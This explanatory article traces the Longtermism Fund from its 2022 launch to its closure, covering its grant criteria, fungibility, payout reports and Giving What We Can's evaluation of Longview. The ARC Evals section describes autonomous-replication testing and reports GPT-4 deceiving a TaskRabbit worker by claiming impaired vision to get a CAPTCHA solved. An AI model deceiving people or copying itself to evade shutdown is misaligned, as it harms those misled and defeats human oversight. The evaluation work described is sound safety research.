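# The Longtermism Fund's payout reports: grants, reasons, evaluation and closure

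## What the fund was for and how it worked

The Longtermism Fund pooled money from ordinary donors and granted it to organisations working to reduce risks from advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Giving What We Can (GWWC) and Longview Philanthropy launched it on 11 August 2022. It became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023, and in 2026 Longview announced that it was closing the fund. By then, according to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million.

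Giving What We Can (GWWC), which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009, promotes giving. It is best known for its pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, which 11,207 people have taken by its own count. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises major donors and runs grant programmes on AI and nuclear weapons policy. GWWC had an audience of small donors, while Longview's staff investigated grants. Townsend (2023) recalls in *Evaluation report* that GWWC initiated the fund and asked Longview to run the grantmaking because of Longview's reputation and its sympathy with the fund's aims.

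Longtermism, the idea behind the fund's original name, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for this view, came out in the United States on 16 August 2022, five days after the fund opened, and in Britain on 1 September. Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) lists interviews with TIME, The Guardian and several large podcasts. In the launch post, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) predicted that longtermism would soon be much more mainstream and asked what newly persuaded readers should do. They thought that some could change career, but that donating was the accessible option for perhaps most people, and a fund would give them somewhere to send the money. In the best case, they imagined the fund following a path like that of GiveWell, a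 charity evaluator that by then moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year from over a hundred thousand donors. The fund granted far less than that, $3.5 million in four years.

### Scope and criteria

The fund was meant to support work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, and work that promotes, improves or puts into practice key longtermist ideas. Within that scope, it would focus on organisations that had a compelling and transparent case for cost-effectiveness, one that most donors interested in longtermism would understand, and that might benefit from having many donors instead of one. For example, Townsend and colleagues suggested that a group that explains longtermist ideas to the public may be more effective if it can show that the public pays for it.

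The fund joined its two criteria with "and/or", so on a literal reading an organisation that needed a broad donor base might qualify even if no outsider could follow the case for funding it. In practice the first criterion, legibility (how easily a donor without specialist knowledge can follow the case for a grant), seems to have mattered more. The launch post presents legibility as what set the fund apart, and Michael Townsend, the GWWC researcher who answered most questions about the fund, spoke of a "requirement for legibility". The later wording, on Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, is stricter and describes a preference for projects that meet both criteria.

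The launch post also named four organisations that the fund would probably have supported if it had been making grants that day: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks (for its nuclear weapons work), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Centre for the Governance of AI. All four were established institutions with a public profile.

### How a grant came about

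Longview researched and chose the grants. GWWC handled communications, including the text of the launch post and, later, the payout reports, so the people who explained each grant to donors had not chosen it.

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the first payout report, describes how Longview chose the grants. Longview's staff spent thousands of hours a year looking for cost-effective opportunities for all of their donors, then picked those that fitted the fund's scope, rather than searching separately for the fund. Longview knew some recipients well because it had provided their seed money or helped to set them up. For others, it assessed another funder's evaluation. The size of a grant depended on how much the fund held and how much the recipient needed.

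Organisations could not apply to the fund, so a project unknown to Longview's staff and contacts had no formal way to seek a grant. Replying to a reader's comment on the launch post, Townsend said the fund would not take applications for the time being and would review the policy within the first year.

Another commenter, Nuño Sempere, said that none of the listed fund managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants in particular can be hard to judge. Townsend answered that the whole Longview team contributed, and that grants in those two fields would rely heavily on outside specialists, including those at Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the area, and the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange.

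### The Long-Term Future Fund and the problem of legibility

Donors who cared about the long-term future could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was run by EA Funds and was the most popular longtermist option among GWWC's members. It made small and medium grants, often to early-career researchers or projects that were just getting started, and anyone could apply. Its managers chose not to require that grants be easy for the public to understand. Townsend and colleagues praised the LTFF but aimed their own fund at donors who were newer to the subject and would prefer to support larger organisations whose work needs less explaining. Townsend added in the comments that EA Funds had considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund" and, as he understood it, had dropped the plan for lack of capacity.

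Sempere thought a legibility rule might help longtermism grow but might also exclude some opportunities, and suspected that the best ones were among those excluded. Sempere gave no argument for this suspicion in the comment. One possible reason is that if a newcomer can see the merits of a project, other funders have probably seen them too, so the neglected projects will tend to be the ones that are hard to explain.

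Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch and was later a manager of the LTFF, replied that the drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker can recognise an excellent project that the public would not understand and forward it to a funder without that constraint. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who had been involved in some of the planning, thought such projects already had good options through the LTFF and the FTX regranting programme.

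Townsend agreed with both and conceded to Sempere that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might well do more good per dollar than a typical grant from the new fund, though this was hard to judge before the new fund had made any. (He withdrew the concession in a footnote to the Townsend evaluation of November 2023 because he now knew both funds better.) But he had just checked the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and a significant share of what they supported seemed legible enough for the Longtermism Fund to have paid for it. He concluded that the fund would not run out of suitable recipients, and that projects outside its remit would find it no harder to raise money than before.

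Zhang's and Parikh's replies both depend on other funders having money for projects the fund turns away. One source was the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) explains that the programme gave independent part-time grantmakers their own budgets to find what large funders miss, especially new projects and people. By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund had recruited more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them. They had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, 110 of them for less than $50,000. The programme was close to ideal for small, unusual projects with no track record, but it was a trial due to end that autumn, and the team only tentatively thought it should continue in some form.

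Three months after the exchange, on 10 November 2022, the Future Fund's team resigned, as Fortune (2022) reported. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had already committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next morning and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, resigned as chief executive, according to Morris (2022), in *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*.

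Parikh's reply then depended on the LTFF alone, and the LTFF was soon short of money itself. In August 2023 Linch and calebp, who had answered Sempere a year earlier, wrote in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023) that the LTFF would ideally spend about $6.2 million over the next six months but could expect only about $2.1 million, even after Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar donated. They attributed much of the fall in donations to the FTX crash. An appeal eased the shortage within weeks, so the shortage weakened Parikh's reply but did not refute it. Still, referrals to the LTFF were useful only to the extent that it could fund them, and it had little money for a good part of the Longtermism Fund's first year.

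Neither of the funders Parikh named still exists. The LTFF's managers have since stepped back, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds has launched a successor, which for now will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

### Fungibility

Townsend's findings from the databases can be used to argue against the fund as well as for it. If large foundations were already paying for so much legible work, a donor could fairly ask what another donation to the same sort of organisation would add.

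Suppose that a research institute needs $1,000,000 and a foundation intends to cover all of it. A fund of small donors then gives the institute $100,000. In response, the foundation reduces its own grant to $900,000 and spends the $100,000 it saved on the next project on its list, a laboratory. The institute has the same amount it would have had anyway, and the donors have in effect funded a laboratory they have never heard of. Economists and grantmakers call such money fungible. Money can also be partly fungible. If the foundation cuts its grant by only $60,000, the institute gains $40,000 and the laboratory gets the other $60,000.

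Before the summer of 2023, an extra dollar that the LTFF raised from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give EA Funds a dollar less, as Linch and calebp acknowledged. The matching arrangement was partly a remedy, because an extra dollar from the public then brought in more money from Open Philanthropy, up to a ceiling.

Townsend and colleagues acknowledged that their grants would in many cases be fungible, because major funders would respond by giving less to the same recipients. Their main defence was that this is fine so long as the freed money goes somewhere good. A donor who trusts Open Philanthropy and Longview's wealthy clients to choose well loses little if the laboratory gets the $100,000 instead of the institute. They added that some recipients would prefer a large pool of individual donors to a single foundation, which would let the foundations concentrate on niche projects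 that suit them better. This second argument holds even if the grants are completely fungible, because the institute still ends up with a different set of supporters. That can help, but only if the recipient needs to look independent.

They also argued that more money in total means more projects funded, since plenty of valuable work fell just below funders' bar. They cited the FTX Future Fund's open call, which accepted only 4% of applications. That figure alone shows little, because most of the rejected applications may have been poor or off-topic. More usefully, the fund also reported that its first reviewers thought 20% of more than 1,700 applications deserved fairly close consideration. It funded 18% of those, leaving about 280 serious proposals without money from the fund. FTX's collapse can only have added to the number of unfunded proposals, so although it damaged the reply about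 legibility, it probably strengthened this argument.

Another argument for the fund was the hope that, as it grew, it might become able to find projects that nobody else would have supported. In November 2023, the Townsend evaluation still described many of the fund's grants as highly fungible, and judged a donation to the LTFF more likely to pay for work that would otherwise go unfunded.

The defence fails for donors who do not share the other funders' priorities, and the launch post said that such donors might not want to give. Suppose a donor cares about nuclear war and thinks the worry about AI is overblown. The fund makes a grant to a nuclear policy group, and a foundation withdraws the same amount and spends it on AI safety. The donor has in effect paid for AI safety work, which they were trying to avoid. The defence also fails for people who give to a public fund because they distrust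 the judgement of large foundations. Giving What We Can later advised donors to check whether they agreed with Open Philanthropy's past grants. That is sensible advice, but it covers only part of the money, because many of Longview's own recommendations are not public.

Fungibility also limits what a donor can learn from any payout report. The report lists recipients and amounts, but where the money made a difference depends on how other funders responded.

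### What GWWC promised to report

The launch post said that the fund would make grants approximately once a quarter. Sempere asked whether there would be write-ups like those from EA Funds. On 13 August 2022 Townsend answered that Giving What We Can (GWWC) would release payout reports "each quarter when we disburse funds (likely bi-annually)", which seems to describe two different schedules. The first report gave the schedule as approximately every six months. Almost exactly a year after Townsend's answer, a forum user asked in the same thread when the next round would come, and Townsend promised a report the following week that would explain the delay. In that report GWWC apologised for being two months later than it would have liked and kept the six-month target.

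The commitment on content was more definite. Townsend had not yet decided on a format, but the aim was to explain the reasoning behind each grant to donors. The launch post said this reasoning should make sense to people with varying levels of background knowledge. GWWC did not promise to publish the case against a grant, the options Longview had rejected, or any follow-up on what the money achieved.

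## The two reports written by Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can published the first report on 20 December 2022 and the second in August 2023. By the first report, 295 donors had given just over $175,000, and the fund had granted $175,000 to four organisations. By the second report, the fund had 598 donors and had raised more than $750,000 in total, and it made five more grants totalling $562,000. The two rounds totalled $737,000, nearly everything the fund had received.

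For each grant, GWWC described the recipient and added a short comment from Longview on the reason for the grant and the intended use of the money.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Cause | Intended use | Longview's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $70,000 | AI | Graduate students, affiliated researchers, infrastructure | Record of training alignment researchers and building the academic field |
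| Dec 2022 | SecureBio | $60,000 | Biosecurity | Scientists, an air sanitisation trial, a policy unit | Focus on the most extreme biological risks; record of promising approaches |
| Dec 2022 | Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | $30,000 | General longtermist research | Researchers, fellows, research support | Record of research useful for decisions; promising plans on existential risk |
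| Dec 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Nuclear | Policy work, advocacy, fellowships | Focus on extreme nuclear risks; concrete proposals; contacts in US security circles |
| Aug 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000 | AI | Mainly staff, possibly computing | Strong plan for AI governance; promising early progress |
| Aug 2023 | Wattenberg and Viégas, Harvard | $110,000 | AI | Computing cluster, graduate students or postdocs | Excellent reviews of earlier work |
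| Aug 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme (NTI Bio) | $100,000 | Biosecurity | Expert workshop, some staff time | Probably its best project without other funding; record of similar projects |
| Aug 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD) | $80,000 | Biosecurity | Part of one director's salary | Makes all of the centre's work more effective; pressing need for money for the post |
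| Aug 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000 | Nuclear | Workshops, staff time | Direct relevance to extreme nuclear risks; analysis that policymakers take seriously |

### Why the fund spread its money

AI received $70,000 of the $175,000 in December, or 40%, and $330,000 of the $562,000 in August, or about 59%. The shares for biosecurity (about a third) and nuclear weapons (about 9%) hardly changed. In December another 17% went to Rethink Priorities for general research, a category that got nothing in August, and AI's share grew by roughly that much. The rise also depended on a single large grant to ARC Evals, without which AI would have received only 32% of the August money.

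In the December report, Giving What We Can stated a policy of supporting several causes. It argued that the major risks differ in size, severity and how many promising projects need money, and that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. The fund therefore aimed to support good organisations across biosecurity, AI and nuclear risk, in proportions that would give donors an idea of how it might spend money later.

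Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to spread money across causes. A grantmaker who is unsure, but thinks AI projects probably do more good per dollar, should fund only AI until the best projects there have what they need, and $175,000 was unlikely to be enough for that. But if the best guesses for the three causes are about equal, spreading the money does as much good on average, and a small side benefit is enough to justify it. GWWC had such a benefit in mind, since varied grants would show donors how many approaches there are to improving the long-term future. That seems a fair reason for a fund that hoped to attract newcomers.

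GWWC expected to keep the policy for the foreseeable future, but could imagine dropping it if there were a "persistent and notable difference" in cost-effectiveness between causes. The fund would then probably support the best opportunities within its scope, even if they were all in one field. GWWC did not say how large or lasting the difference would have to be. It did not return to the question in August, so donors could not tell whether AI's larger share reflected a new view of the causes or just that ARC Evals could use a lot of money.

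### Training researchers at CHAI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. One technique it studies is value learning, in which a system infers people's wishes from their words and actions, so its designers do not have to write down a complete goal in advance.

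Longview based its case for the grant on CHAI's record of training alignment researchers and building an academic field around them, not on any particular piece of this research. The grant would therefore reduce risk indirectly, by helping to support graduate students, some of whom would go on to do alignment work that makes later systems safer. That is a respectable case for funding a university centre, but the report included no figures for how many people CHAI had trained or where they had gone.

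A few months later, Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers between May 2022 and April 2023. Four students finished their doctorates and went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a postdoctoral position at Berkeley and FAR.ai, a new safety research company that the fund later supported. CHAI researchers also found a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs but that, according to Russell, no human would fall for. The result matters for safety because it shows that a system can excel in ordinary play and still fail badly in situations its designers never tried.

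Two-thirds of the period Russell covered fell before January 2023, when the grant was due. These results therefore support Longview's judgement of CHAI's record, but donors can learn very little from them about what their $70,000 did. CHAI remains active. In 2026 it invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

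### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

The largest grant went to ARC Evals, then a project of the Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do a specific harmful thing. The testers gave the model tasks it would need to complete as steps toward that harm and saw how far it got. These tests measure what a model could do if it did not refuse, whereas a model can pass an ordinary safety check by refusing the request.

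ARC Evals focused on a capability it called autonomous replication. A model with this capability could keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Criminals could exploit such a model, and a model with harmful goals of its own might become very hard to shut down.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and Claude, and ARC Evals published an account of its tests in March 2023. It found that neither model could complete even fairly basic steps towards replicating itself, according to a separate Giving What We Can page about the organisation. Some of their abilities were still alarming. By pretending to be a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 convinced a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots.

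The plan for reducing risk had two steps. Before a company releases a powerful new system, someone tests whether it is capable of potentially catastrophic activities. If it is, the company has to give strong guarantees that the system will not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the testing. Testing lowers risk only if somebody acts on the results, and ARC Evals could not stop a release, so the plan relied on companies or governments to enforce the second step. Negative results need care, because a model may fail to show a capability only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions.

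Giving What We Can cited the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of early success. On the separate page, it added that Beth Barnes, who ran the project, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, had helped pioneer the main method AI companies use to align their models. The partnerships were the stronger evidence, since an outside tester can do little without access to unreleased models, but they did not show that a test had ever changed a company's decision.

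ARC Evals soon left the Alignment Research Center and became an independent nonprofit called METR. Of the three AI grantees, it has the most visible results. It found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as central to forecasts of when AI will transform society. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a survey about model use that METR considered weak evidence. This review is closer to the second step of the original plan, because an outside body was now checking a company's argument that its systems were safe enough.

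Longview picked well, but it is much harder to say how much of METR's work the fund's donors paid for. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, about 77 times the fund's $220,000 grant. Longview Philanthropy's announcement of the fund's 2024 report summarised the result of that grant as "Automated AI evaluations". It also noted that another Longview fund or one of its partners had given METR more money on Longview's recommendation.

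METR would also have been a good example of the fund's other criterion, that a recipient should benefit from having many donors. It relies on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy, and it does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. GWWC did not make this argument for the grant in August 2023.

### Looking inside AI systems

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas lead a group at Harvard that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system and why it gives the answers it does. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text rather than writing out the rules it follows. This produces a network of simple units, called neurons, whose workings are described by a large set of numbers. The developers can look up any of these numbers but mostly don't know what they mean.

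On its page about the grant, Giving What We Can illustrated how little researchers understood. Wattenberg was a key contributor to a project that investigated how a single neuron commonly represents several concepts, which makes the neuron hard to label. When OpenAI tried to explain the neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, it found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200, or 0.3%.

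The Harvard group planned to look for models of the world inside neural networks, such as a representation of the board in the game Othello, and to build tools to help other researchers do the same. Wattenberg and Viégas hoped this would eventually lead to dashboards that display what an AI system believes about its user and itself. A developer with such a dashboard might notice that a model was deceiving people, or perhaps even find out what goals it had learned.

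GWWC was more confident in the report than on the linked page. In the report, it called a better understanding of AI systems "among the more straightforward ways" to make sure they are safe. On the page, it called the dashboards very ambitious and wrote that their feasibility remained to be seen. The more cautious version seems to me to fit the evidence GWWC presented, but donors had to follow a link to find it.

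The evidence for this grant was mostly other experts' opinions. Longview asked researchers about the quality and potential impact of the group's work, then met Wattenberg and Viégas to discuss how they would use the money. That is a sensible way for generalists to judge a technical field. However, GWWC did not name or quote these researchers, so donors had to take the most important evidence on trust, even though the fund's selling point was that they could follow its reasoning.

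The group did build a dashboard, a prototype called TalkTuner that is described by Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard centre that studies the internet and society. It runs on one of Meta's open LLaMA models and shows the chatbot's assumptions about the user, such as age, gender and income, along with its confidence in them. The user can change these assumptions with sliders. When the group tested it on volunteers, three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

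TalkTuner achieves part of what Wattenberg and Viégas hoped for. It reveals a model's assumptions about its user, but detecting deception or reading off a model's goals is much harder. Plenty of basic work remained in January 2025, when Sharkey, Chughtai, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

In January 2024, five months after the payout report, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $1,000,000 over two years for the same group, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. The money was for research on whether language models have internal models of their users and of themselves, which is very close to the dashboard idea.

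The effect of the fund's $110,000 depends on how much Open Philanthropy, a far richer funder that was about to support the group anyway, had planned to give. If Open Philanthropy had always intended to give exactly $1,000,000, the fund's grant raised the group's total to $1,110,000 and let it buy computers and hire people some months earlier. If Open Philanthropy had planned to give $1,110,000 and subtracted what the fund had covered, the group gained only time, and the fund's donors in effect paid for some other Open Philanthropy project.

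It is no safer to draw the opposite conclusion, that the first grant was decisive. Early work on the new cluster could have persuaded Open Philanthropy to give, but five months is a short time for that, and Wattenberg and Viégas were already well regarded. The date and size of the second grant fit all of these possibilities. Deciding between them would require knowing what Open Philanthropy was planning in the summer of 2023 and what the group would have done without the fund's money. TalkTuner does not settle the matter either, since Open Philanthropy also funded it.

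### The other six grants

Longview argued explicitly that the work supported by two of the biosecurity grants would otherwise be hard to fund. NTI Bio wanted to hold a workshop where experts would recommend ways to discourage states from building biological weapons. Longview thought this was probably the most promising NTI Bio work that would otherwise go unfunded, and restricted the grant to the workshop.

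SoGive, a charity evaluator, had recently written about the Nuclear Threat Initiative's financial reserves. In a footnote, Giving What We Can replied that the post was not directly relevant, because the grant was for work that was unlikely to go ahead without it, and that the fund had taken no view on what SoGive wrote. But the reserves matter unless Longview had good reason to think the charity would not use them, because a charity with ample reserves could have paid for the workshop itself. Restricting a grant stops a charity from spending it on something else, but does not show that the charity would have left the project unfunded.

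The argument for CCDD, an epidemiology centre led by Marc Lipsitch, is easier to check. Most of the centre's money comes from the US government and large foundations, which generally pay for research but not administration. CCDD told Longview that it could therefore have difficulty funding its Director of Research and Administration, Laurie Coe, whose work supports everyone else's. That would explain why other funders would leave this gap, but the report did not say what the centre would have done if nobody had filled it.

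The case for SecureBio relied heavily on its leader, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who invented gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. GWWC listed journals that had published Esvelt's work and five media outlets that had covered it, which is evidence of Esvelt's standing more than of the merits of the air sanitisation trial that the grant would help to fund. Rethink Priorities' team, which later became the Existential Security Team, was to study questions such as whether to invest in new longtermist causes. The Council on Strategic Risks worked on policies to keep a crisis from escalating into nuclear war. Carnegie's James Acton and Jamie Kwong planned workshops where experts would map the routes by which a conflict might turn nuclear, try to estimate how likely each was, and look for ways to block them.

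Longview Philanthropy later gave one-line results for the three non-AI grants of August 2023. It wrote that Carnegie's project "revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain", a modest but believable result for an attempt to estimate such probabilities. It also wrote, without explaining what changed, that NTI Bio "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", the treaty that bans these weapons. That is a large claim for a workshop. Longview described the CCDD grant as having supplemented research funding, which is odd because the money was meant for a post that research funders would not pay for.

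### Mistakes, delays and a request from a donor

Giving What We Can briefly published the December report with the wrong grant sizes, then corrected them and added a footnote. In the same report, it announced that the fund would pay the grants in January 2023. Eight months later, it wrote that it should not have given a date, because the fund was still checking the recipients and drawing up grant agreements, and did not fully control how long this would take.

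For the August round, GWWC waited to announce the grants until every recipient had passed these checks and the final agreements were being signed. Waiting made the announcement more reliable but also later, and GWWC attributed the report's two-month delay partly to the time it took to pay the grants. None of these faults seems to have changed who received money, and they mattered mostly because donors had little information besides the reports.

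Most readers who commented on the December report on the Effective Altruism Forum thanked GWWC or congratulated the recipients. One donor was grateful for the transparency and hoped for more in-depth reasoning behind future grants and news of their outcomes the following year. GWWC partly met the first request. The August descriptions were longer, and some linked to pages with more detail, but the descriptions still gave only reasons in favour of each grant. The August report had no news of what the December recipients had done with their money, and Longview's list of results, published in 2024, began with the grants made in 2023.

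## The November 2023 evaluation and the handover to Longview

In November 2023, Giving What We Can (GWWC) published an evaluation of the Longtermism Fund, whose payout reports it had been writing. Michael Townsend, the main author, had read some of Longview's internal files and found that they usually included the case against a grant, which the payout reports had left out. GWWC decided to recommend the fund. By then it had handed the fund over to Longview, because judging a fund it had helped to create was awkward.

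### Why GWWC evaluated grantmakers

Giving What We Can (GWWC) does not assess individual charities. It passes on the recommendations of organisations that do, which it calls evaluators. These include both charity researchers such as GiveWell and grantmakers such as Longview. Before 2023, as GWWC acknowledges, it chose evaluators by factors such as their reputation and whether their stated approach seemed to suit its donors. Others did much the same. In *Evaluating the evaluators* (2022), GWWC's new research team of two counted more than 40 organisations and projects in this kind of giving. Over 25 of them only raised money and had no researchers of their own, so they had to trust others' judgement on little evidence. The team proposed to check the evaluators.

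A reader of the plan asked where the chain of evaluations would stop, since someone could evaluate GWWC and someone else could evaluate that evaluator. GWWC replied that each layer of evaluation has to add enough value to be worthwhile, and that a second layer now did but a third did not.

For the first round, GWWC picked two evaluators in each of three fields. In catastrophic risk it chose the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Longview's fund. Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend (2023) gave the reasons in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. GWWC's donors had given most to the LTFF, and other fundraising organisations were curious about Longview. GWWC had asked 16 of these organisations which evaluator they might start to rely on after a good review, and six named Longview. GWWC left a third candidate, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, for later.

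That omission matters because the standard for a recommendation was comparative. GWWC had first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet that test, so it settled for asking whether any option it had evaluated was clearly better. Townsend conceded in the question session that if a field has only one evaluator, that evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if GWWC was not particularly impressed by its work.

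The exercise was still more than a formality. In the same round, GWWC decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations and abandoned its evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute. When GWWC announced the results on the forum, one commenter admitted that they had expected "a rubber stamp on the EA ecosystem" and had been wrong.

### What GWWC could examine

GWWC spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. It began with a general list of questions, asked for documents, and then narrowed the list to the questions whose answers would determine whether it should rely on the evaluator. It shared its thinking with the evaluators along the way and asked them to respond.

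Longview gave GWWC some private material on every grant the fund had made. According to Townsend, for several grants this was nearly the full internal case. For the rest, GWWC saw only what Longview had sent to donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. GWWC also read some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, which were relevant because a donation to the fund could free money for Longview's wealthy clients to spend elsewhere. In addition, it read Longview's grantee questionnaires, its written grant process and an annotated list of its advisers.

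Longview had anonymised some key considerations because they were sensitive. Townsend and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who contributed extensively, had some grantmaking experience in the field but no deep knowledge of its subjects. They consulted outside reviewers only once they had a draft, and two of the three reviewers worked at Founders Pledge, which ran the rival fund that GWWC had not yet examined. GWWC could therefore judge whether Longview asked sensible questions better than it could judge whether the answers were right.

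### How Longview decided

Longview starts with a long list of projects that its network recommends or that are in a promising field, then narrows it down. The size of the network and how actively Longview used it surprised GWWC. GWWC saw that the advisers had often discussed the arguments for and against a particular grant. This partly answers Nuño Sempere's worry at the launch about the fund managers' expertise. Townsend also thought Longview's own staff could generally follow the technical details.

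Longview's staff fill in a template for the grants they investigate, which prompts them for a theory of change (how the money is supposed to reduce a risk) and for what would happen without Longview's funding. In the files GWWC read, staff often also covered the project's possible harms, the track records of the people involved and the views of advisers. They wrote down the case against the grant and, if they went ahead, why they found the case in favour stronger.

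Much of the fund's money was fungible, so its value depended on Longview working well with other funders. GWWC found references to one case where Longview and another funder agreed to support the same project and decided together how much each would give, and to another where they shared internal reasoning. GWWC was confident that Longview talked to other funders and considered how to coordinate with them, but Townsend cautioned that it had not checked any detailed example directly.

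Longview ranked its current options roughly and informally and funded the top ones. Some other evaluators, including the LTFF, instead score each proposal and fund those above a fixed bar. Suppose a grantmaker has five proposals in the spring and five better ones in the autumn, with enough money for two each time. With a fixed bar, it might fund one in the spring and three in the autumn. If it only ranks its current proposals, it funds two each time, including a spring proposal that is worse than one it rejects in the autumn. Longview reduced this problem by also considering whether to save the money or pass a project to another funder.

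GWWC raised the lack of a bar with Longview and came to think it may be the right choice. Longview argued that defining and updating a bar takes time that staff could spend finding or checking grants, and that it made few enough grants to keep track of how they compared. It would reconsider if the number grew. Having no bar seems reasonable for a fund that had made nine grants in a year, though it makes Longview's standards hard for outsiders to check.

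The biggest gap in the evidence was that GWWC saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then declined to fund. A grantmaker that approved nearly everything could write files as well argued as a very selective grantmaker's, so GWWC would have needed to read more of the rejections to tell the two apart.

### Two grants in detail

Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients. The first came from the fund itself. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, and there were apparently good but confidential reasons why the fund in particular should pay for it. Longview consulted the previous funder, which had technical expertise, and two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the most qualified people imaginable to advise on this grant. The references Longview collected on the people the grant would support were very positive. Longview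 also planned how to follow up and made some of the funding conditional on performance in the first year.

GWWC looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones. But it had no direct experience in the technical area of the work, so it had to take most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. It could therefore say that the argument was coherent, but could not confirm that the grant was a good one.

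The second grant was several years old and came from Longview's other grantmaking. GWWC knew the recipient, so it could judge the reasoning for itself and look at what happened afterwards. Several funders wanted to support this organisation. In such cases, each funder may hold back in the hope that another will pay, and a project that they all think deserves $500,000 may get nothing. Longview calculated its share with the explicit aim of avoiding this, but it had redacted the calculation in the documents that GWWC saw.

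Longview had discussed possible conflicts of interest, the potential downsides of the recipient's work and the reasons it might fail to repeat its earlier success. However, its notes on the individuals involved contained no negative points. GWWC agreed that these people had good track records, but Townsend took the absence of criticism as a sign that Longview had not been entirely even-handed.

Longview had also made concrete forecasts of how the recipient would do on key metrics in the years after the grant. It gave GWWC two follow-up documents but had not comprehensively checked the forecasts in either. GWWC did so itself using public information and found that the recipient had performed at or above the level Longview expected.

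This is the only place in the evaluation where GWWC compared Longview's predictions with what later happened, and the result is encouraging. But the comparison covers only one grant, made outside the fund, to an organisation that several funders already liked. An organisation can meet its targets without reducing any catastrophic risk, and given the other funders' interest, this one might have met them without Longview's money.

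### Uneven investigations and one-sided reports

Not all of Longview's investigations were as thorough as these two. In at least one case, GWWC found very little discussion of how large the grant should be. The amount of written reasoning also varied a lot, although GWWC could not tell whether Longview had done less work on some grants or just shared less of it. Larger grants mostly had longer write-ups, which is a sensible way to divide staff time.

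The way Longview handled forecasts looks like a more serious weakness. Forecasts were an optional part of an investigation, and Longview told GWWC that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. Disappointing projects are less likely to have their grants renewed, so Longview would mostly be checking forecasts for projects that had gone well. It would need to check the failures too to find out whether it was too optimistic.

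GWWC was most critical of its own work on the public reports. In almost all cases where it could see the fund's internal reasoning, Longview had considered the possible downsides or the case against the grant, but none of this appeared in the reports. Townsend largely attributed the omission to GWWC, which had written the reports with Longview's support. He still thought that the reports contained useful information about the recipients, and that Longview's short comments generally summarised its internal view well. But the reports were of limited value to a donor who wanted to understand the reasoning behind a grant. The LTFF published less information overall, but what it published was more even-handed.

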